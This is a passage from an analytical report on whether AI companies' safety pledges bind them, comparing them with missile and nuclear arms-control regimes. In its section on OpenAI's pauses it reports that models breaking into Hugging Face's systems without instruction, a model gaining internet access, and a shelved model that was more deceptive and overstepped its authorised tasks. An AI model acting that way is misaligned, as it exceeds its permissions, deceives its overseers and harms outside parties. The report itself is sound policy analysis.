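Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards and the others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would fall behind in safety research too. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might find the higher levels impossible to reach. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

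The argument about competition is partly right, because the public is exposed to every company's models. But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It says it had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company. The argument is also much weaker against a pause of a few weeks than against a pause of a year. And because any developer can use it, it is a poor basis for restraint by any of them.

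Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

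Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also gave a better defence in its announcement, saying it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic may never have broken its promise to pause. It had always described the policy as open to revision, and it says the situation it feared, having to stop alone, "has not yet arisen". But such a promise matters only when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected that to happen. The critics are right that outsiders can no longer rely on a promise of this kind. In the terms used for treaties, Anthropic's compliance was good, but the promise had little depth.

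### The review of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts had 37 indicators to consider and decided for themselves how much each mattered. On a scale up to 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

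Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, because those companies' customers choose the safety controls. These are fair objections to the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

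The comparison shows only what companies wrote, and does not establish that any of them trained a model that the old text would have stopped. It also singles out companies that had made promises, since Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework to weaken.

OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's retreat. One of the experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which gives Anthropic too much of the blame.

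Promises other than safety pledges also became expensive to keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use of their models between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence work.

### Requirements that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. But since April 2025, OpenAI has said it may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

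These conditions are sensible, and outsiders would at least learn from the public announcement that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions are met. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can reject that advice.

Anthropic's third version goes further by making the company's remaining promises to delay a model depend on what competitors do. Those promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

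| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

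The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, even though it gave that situation as its reason for changing the policy and it is probably the most likely one. The second promise is particularly hard to trigger because it requires every competitor to act responsibly. If five competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of containing the risk, the chance that all five would do so is 33 percent. The list of contents in Anthropic's July 2026 version, the fourth revision since February, still includes these commitments.

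Making restraint conditional can be reasonable. In the repeated game described earlier, the threat of retaliation keeps both sides cooperating. A company that relaxes its safeguards after a rival's careless release takes away some of the rival's advantage. But as with missile sales, the retaliation mostly harms people who had nothing to do with the breach. Mistakes are also likely, because companies know little about one another's safeguards. A company that wrongly concluded that a rival had been careless could lower its own standards and give the rival a reason to do the same.

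### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this form of training, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two developments as background: OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking under the company's own framework. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models had been working with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test them fully, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

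This is some of the best public evidence that a published threshold affected an AI company's decision. When OpenAI slowed down, it cited the framework's Critical level, which called for safeguards during development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. But the framework didn't require a pause, and OpenAI paused only after its models had escaped. California's frontier AI law also gave the company a legal reason to act. The break-in probably explains the decision best, with the framework helping to determine what the company did next.

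OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the pause, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

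An incident again explains the timing of the second pause. Public pressure may help explain why it was broader, because by then the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. No earlier promise seems to have required the pause. On 28 September, while OpenAI was in the middle of the pause, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

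OpenAI has said that its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. That is plausible, but the pause may have hurt OpenAI less than it seemed. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing training could have freed some chips to serve existing customers.

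In the third decision, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release, Reuters reported on 28 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

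In this case, OpenAI gave up revenue without a new break-in forcing it to act, so its own standards are a more convincing explanation than they were for the pauses. But customers do not want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions, and after the Hugging Face incident such a model was also an obvious legal risk. OpenAI has not published enough about the tests to show whether the model would have passed a weaker standard.

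Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over lethal and surveillance uses of Claude is a clearer case of a company accepting a financial loss to keep a stated limit. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic forfeited a contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use. No accident had occurred, and the law did not require it to refuse. Refusing may have pleased its staff and some customers, but the company could foresee the loss and accepted it. Anthropic dropped the pause that same year. Losing one customer has a known, limited cost, while a company that stops development could fall behind the leaders.

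### The calls to slow down together

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity. Within days the heads of rival companies called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing and published a long plan for slowing development. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, proposed that American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release.

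Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. He argued that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would give up "relatively little strategic advantage".

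The companies made their firmest promises about the measures that required the least sacrifice. Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither promised to slow down alone. The Future of Life Institute had found the same pattern before July, when Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each expressed support for a possible pause. Their conditions included simultaneous and verifiable action by companies in several countries, and none of them defined what would start or end the pause.

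When AI companies promise to slow down if their competitors do, their public statements don't show whether they would really do so. If they all would slow down on those terms, they have a coordination problem, and a reliable way to check on one another would solve much of it. The nuclear powers' testing halts have lasted partly because a large explosion is so easy to detect. But a company that would rather keep racing can make the same promise, because it doesn't expect the others to agree and so doesn't expect to have to slow down.

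The companies' efforts to make agreement possible are more informative. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a common standards body even before Amodei's call. The idea came from a July essay by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who wanted something like the private regulator that oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backed a bill in Congress that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have less reason to support a law that bound it.

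Distrust was a serious obstacle to an AI pause. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, observed that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Competition with China and opposition from President Trump were also obstacles. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the faults the testers find.

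The Joint Commitment that six companies signed at the end of September provided for auditors but did not limit the pace of development. By December OpenAI was proposing shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, but it had not yet said where the first threshold should be.

### What would show that a promise was binding?

The most useful evidence would be a company delaying a profitable model because of a rule it had published earlier, with no recent accident, lawsuit or public outcry to give it another reason. Documents showing that executives wanted to release the model but followed the rule would strengthen that evidence. OpenAI could publish how often its Safety Advisory Group has asked for more safeguards than managers wanted, and how often its leaders rejected the advice. A record with no rejections would be hard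 to interpret, though, because advisers may avoid recommendations they expect leaders to reject.

Outsiders can more easily observe when a company revises its policy. If a company repeatedly relaxes a threshold shortly before one of its models reaches it, the threshold is not restraining anything. A company could make this harder to do by promising several months' notice before weakening a rule, so that the old rule would still apply to models it had nearly finished. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can drop a safeguard and act on the change the same day.

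The outside evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence if companies let them attend release decisions and publish what they saw. They could report whether anyone mentioned the safety framework when a deadline was at risk, and whether doing so changed the decision. They would learn most from a case where a model narrowly failed its tests just as a competitor was about to release a better model.

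## Which lessons from weapons commitments carry over to AI?

The general lessons of weapons commitments carry over to AI better than the specific arrangements do. Restraint has lasted longest where rivals would soon notice a breach or where breaches were punishable under national law, and there is no reason to expect AI developers to be different. But launch notices and port searches work because missiles are large physical objects, and most of what matters in AI happens inside data centres.

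### Six features compared

The tables rate four weapons commitments and two AI commitments on six features. "Good" means that the feature helps the parties keep the promise. This is not always praise, because a promise can be easy to keep when it requires little.

| Commitment | Can outsiders see a breach? | Is compliance cheap? | Have the capable actors joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Code | Fair: satellites see launches, but only subscribers can read the notices | Good: it takes a notice and an annual form | Fair: the United States, Russia and India have, but China and North Korea have not |
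| Missile Technology Control Regime | Poor: intelligence agencies often find a forbidden sale too late | Poor: exporters lose sales | Fair: Russia and most Western suppliers have, but China and North Korea have not |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Poor: a state can refuse to help without breaking its word | Fair: exercises are cheap, but stopping a partner's cargo costs goodwill | Fair: 116 states have, but China had not by 2018 |
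| Nuclear testing halts | Good for large tests, poor for very small ones | Good for the United States and Russia, which have data from past tests, but only fair for China | Good: only North Korea has openly tested since 1998 |
| US-China AI channel | Poor: an accident inside a company may never come to light | Fair: a call is cheap, but admitting a failure is not | Good: both leading AI powers have |
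| Joint Commitment | Fair: outsiders can learn who the auditor is, but not what it found | Good: it does not delay any model | Fair: six American companies have, but Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers have not |

| Commitment | Could anyone withhold a scarce input? | Does national law back the promise? | Do the parties expect to go on dealing with each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Code | Poor: a state that builds its own missiles needs nothing from the others | Poor: governments send the notices as a matter of policy | Good: notices continued after Russia invaded Ukraine |
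| Missile Technology Control Regime | Fair: engines and guidance parts were scarce in the 1980s but are less so now | Good: members have licensing laws, and the United States adds sanctions | Good: members have worked together since 1987 |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Fair: some seized parts are hard to replace, but many have civilian versions | Good: customs laws apply, often alongside UN sanctions | Good: officials meet and train regularly |
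| Nuclear testing halts | Poor: the nuclear powers already own the material | Fair: there is little national law, but the five oldest nuclear powers have signed a test ban treaty | Good: the main rivals have faced each other for decades |
| US-China AI channel | Fair: the United States restricts China's access to chips, but not as a penalty under this deal | Poor: no known law obliges either government to pass on a warning | Fair: they expect a long rivalry, but also a race that one of them might win |
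| Joint Commitment | Fair: developers need scarce chips, but nobody has threatened to withhold them | Fair: California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but no federal law requires an audit | Fair: companies need the government's goodwill, but a short lead may seem decisive to them |

A single weakness can make a commitment fail, so adding up the ratings would be misleading. The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking included the two most capable states, which expected to deal with each other for decades, but it failed because breaches were hard to prove and stolen designs were valuable. In the export regime, by contrast, licensing laws, American sanctions and the scarcity of some parts partly made up for the high cost of compliance.

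The Joint Commitment is most like the Hague Code, because it is easy to keep and outsiders can check only part of it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of the commitment's measures are things the companies already do or had already promised, so good compliance would not show that the commitment had changed their behavior much.

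AI differs most from weapons in how long the parties expect the contest to last. Rugaber and colleagues report that, on the day of the accord, Trump said the AI race between the United States and China would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". A government that believes this has less reason to protect its reputation with the loser.

The repeated game described earlier shows how much this could matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint survived if a breach stayed hidden for no more than six rounds. Suppose each side also believes there is a 20 percent chance each year that the race will end for good. The discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and restraint survives only if a breach stays hidden for no more than two rounds. This calculation assumes that cheating does not help a side win the race, and the temptation to cheat is greater if it does.

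### Notice of large training runs

The AI equivalent of a launch notice would be a notice before a developer starts to train a very large model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that it could include:

- the expected start and end dates
- the amount of computation
- the kinds of data, such as biological sequences
- the expected level of capability, and whether it approaches a danger threshold
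- the location of the computers and the steps taken to secure them
- the teams that will test the model, and how long they will have

The public would receive some of this information, and the developer's home government the rest. Companies already have all of it, so a notice would take little work to write. It would let testers reserve time and let governments prepare for new kinds of cyberattack.

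Inconsistent figures would expose some false notices. Suppose a company says it will use 100,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip will run at 40 percent of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second. The run would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If the company had declared only 10^26, which would take about 29 days, it would have to explain what the chips would be doing for the other 71.

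This check works only for runs that companies declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that European, American and British policies have all relied on developers to report their own figures, and that none set up an independent way to verify them. Cloud providers' billing records could help, but they don't cover companies that own their computers. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but cannot show whether it is training a model or simulating the climate.

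Software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, it would raise many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5 percent of each kind, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Meters built into the chips would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

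*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes matching every published model to a declared and verified training run. A published model with no matching run would reveal a breach, but this check would not detect models that developers keep secret.

The parallel between giving notice of missile launches and giving notice of AI training runs fails in two ways. A launch notice helps radar operators tell a test from an attack, but nobody would mistake a training run for an attack. Notice of a training run could also speed up the race between AI companies. Belfield notes that companies may fear competitors would change their plans to beat an announced date. A missile test gives neighbours no similar reason to hurry.

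The size of a training run is also an unreliable guide to danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that much of the danger will probably come from later training or from how people use the finished model, and that better methods will allow dangerous runs with less computation. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, for instance, concerned reinforcement learning, which developers usually do after the largest run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model matches the ability of earlier ones with less computation. This would keep the rule up to date, but each revision would bring more developers under it.

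*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require American and Chinese inspectors to be on site and approve each training run above a certain size. This would largely solve the problem of checking declared runs, but it would require far more of both governments than giving notice of a run.

Notifying a developer's own government of large training runs is useful because that government can demand records and send inspectors if it passes a law. It is also practical. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American developers to report such runs. Notices between the United States and China would be of little use until each side had a way to find runs the other had not declared.

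### Shared reports of AI incidents

A channel for AI incidents would carry warnings of accidents that had already begun. The channel Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposal discussed before the summit covered incidents that threaten national security.

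Deciding which AI incidents need an international response is difficult. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, devised eight criteria for making this decision and tried them on ten cases. Five qualified for full escalation and two for an alert. The other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, qualified for neither.

Gomez and colleagues also found that existing laws mostly apply only after harm occurs. On their reading, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident in California only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thief has the model, and the developer may never learn what harm it caused. Public health rules are stricter and require a government to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

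The United States and China could agree on a similar short list. Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event even if no one was harmed: a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. Near misses should probably go to a slower system like aviation's, in which investigators examine them without assigning blame. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Other developers could have learned from those concerns too.

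Checking would depend on where the incident happened. If a model breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may notice and tell its government. If a model deceives its developer during a test, only the company's staff may know. In that case, a warning would have to pass from the company to its own government, then to the other government, and then to whoever could act on it. Norway's notice in 1995 failed at the last of these steps, but an AI warning could fail at the first if the company didn't tell its government.

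Many countries have not tried to fix the reporting of serious AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, recorded 27 provisions that require or recommend such reports and 78 cases where a rule was missing. The United Arab Emirates had 32 provisions on general-purpose AI, but none covered incident reporting.

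Missile notices are a poor model for AI incident reports because they describe something planned and lawful, while an incident report discloses a failure. The report may invite lawsuits and reveal an exploitable weakness to a rival, and the rival may suspect that the reported accident was really an attack. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a rule that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing encourages companies to share information quickly, but such a rule would not reassure a foreign intelligence service.

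Even so, this is the most promising of the three lessons to apply to AI. A government under attack from a runaway foreign model would urgently need to know whether anyone had ordered the attack. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, the title of a commentary by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), is sensible advice. Officials could start by sending each other test messages and reports of minor incidents, so that they would have used the channel before the first serious warning.

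### Stopping smuggled chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Ansari notes that these controls depend on governments being able to tell who uses a chip after its sale, detect chips that reach China through a third country, and stop banned buyers from renting similar computing power. The controls do not provide a way to do any of this.

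Cooperation modelled on the Proliferation Security Initiative could help stop banned buyers from getting AI chips through third countries. Suppose American officials learn that a trading company in one of these countries has ordered 2,000 AI servers for a banned buyer. They could ask the exporting country to refuse a licence, or ask customs officers at a port on the route to open the crates. The officers would need a legal reason to hold the cargo, such as a false declaration. Governments that had rehearsed this together would act faster.

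The shipments would be easier to find if governments tracked chips from the factory onwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry, identity checks on buyers and ways to confirm where a chip is after it is sold. An inspector could then compare the chips in a data centre with those in the registry. At present nobody outside the supply chain can say with confidence how many chips are missing.

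Smugglers of AI chips have to succeed many times, because a large training run needs thousands of chips. This seems to give the authorities only a limited advantage, because buyers can order extra chips to make up for those they lose. A buyer who wants 100,000 chips and loses a fifth of every shipment can order 125,000. Governments would have to stop 80 percent of the chips to make that buyer order 500,000.

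The comparison with weapons cargo also has legal and political limits. UN resolutions gave governments a legal reason to stop North Korean cargo, but no resolution covers AI chips, and China could veto any that did. Officials in a transit country might see chip restrictions as American trade policy and prefer not to anger China, a major customer. A banned buyer can also avoid customs by renting computers abroad, and thieves can send a stolen model abroad over the internet.

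Chip interdiction would work best among close allies that already have similar export laws. But it would make the channel for incident warnings harder to build, because the United States would be organising other countries against the country it wanted those warnings from. The Proliferation Security Initiative rarely faced this conflict, because its main targets were countries with which Washington had few other dealings.

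Chips could also serve as a reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for countries to accept common rules. Rocket parts served the same purpose in the missile regime's bargain with Brazil. But chips are an attractive reward only while they are hard to get elsewhere, and Ansari warns that this period is getting shorter.

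### How far do nuclear analogies go?

Much of the thinking about international AI rules borrows from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and collects the main objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons have one purpose, while people use AI throughout the economy. AI is mostly software, which is hard to find and easy to copy. Private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of the atomic bomb.

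Lawfare adds that owning a general-purpose technology reveals little about how a state means to use it, so observers find it harder to tell defence from preparation for attack. The missile regime faced a milder form of this problem with space rockets, and its members controlled them regardless of their stated purpose, which was possible because few companies built rockets. A similar rule for AI would affect businesses in nearly every industry.

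Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. Nuclear history provides warnings about what fails, examples of bold proposals that governments once took seriously, and a vocabulary for discussing rivalry. One warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it seemed to lock in the American lead. China made a similar complaint about the missile regime, and could make the same one about a chip agreement written in Washington.

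This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that any nuclear rule would work for AI. The review could not have shown this either, because Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI and discussed a nuclear case or theory in some depth. These criteria excluded any writer who found the comparison useless and recommended nothing.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that inspectors could concentrate on the specialised chips used to train AI models. It also argues that if researchers develop secure ways to inspect these chips, the burden on states might be similar to or lighter than the one they accepted for nuclear inspections. This answers the objection that inspectors cannot see software, but only for training. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Once a developer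 releases a model's weights, or a thief copies them, controls on the chips that trained it come too late.

The objections are therefore stronger against copying nuclear institutions than against using the evidence on why states keep promises. That evidence is not specific to nuclear technology, since it also comes from whaling, oil tankers and chemical factories, where private companies had to change their conduct.

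### Do pledges delay law or prepare for it?

The wording of some pledges supports the view that pledges prepare for law. The 2023 commitments were meant to "advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The Joint Commitment says that codifying its four steps may eventually make sense. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that informal measures between states can start small and grow into formal rules, which is useful when trust is low.

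Such statements are easy to make, and the Hague Code's founders had similar hopes. Better evidence comes from California and the EU, which made safety frameworks compulsory after companies had promised and published them.

The case that pledges delay law rests mostly on events in Washington. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said on the day of the accord that the government would not limit AI development. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. Some supporters like the accord for this reason. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

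More than three years after the first White House pledges, Congress had still not passed the regulations that were supposed to follow them. But the deadlock began before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused it. When House Speaker Mike Johnson explained the lack of a law, he said that technology had made an earlier congressional report obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". He did not say that the companies' promises had made a law unnecessary. Lawmakers may think so privately, and a pledge gives reluctant politicians an excuse not to legislate. A bill that lost votes because members cited the accord would be stronger evidence that the accord delayed regulation.

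Pledges seem to influence what a law contains more than whether it passes. The Security Council, for example, adopted the export regime's list of missile goods only after North Korea's nuclear test. The Joint Commitment would be much less useful to Congress after a serious AI accident than that list was to the Council, because it sets only broad requirements for an audit. Outside evaluators have begun to work out the details. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) reports that more than 200 people signed a letter in September 2026 on the minimum conditions for credible evaluations, and called for these to be standardised, codified and enforced.
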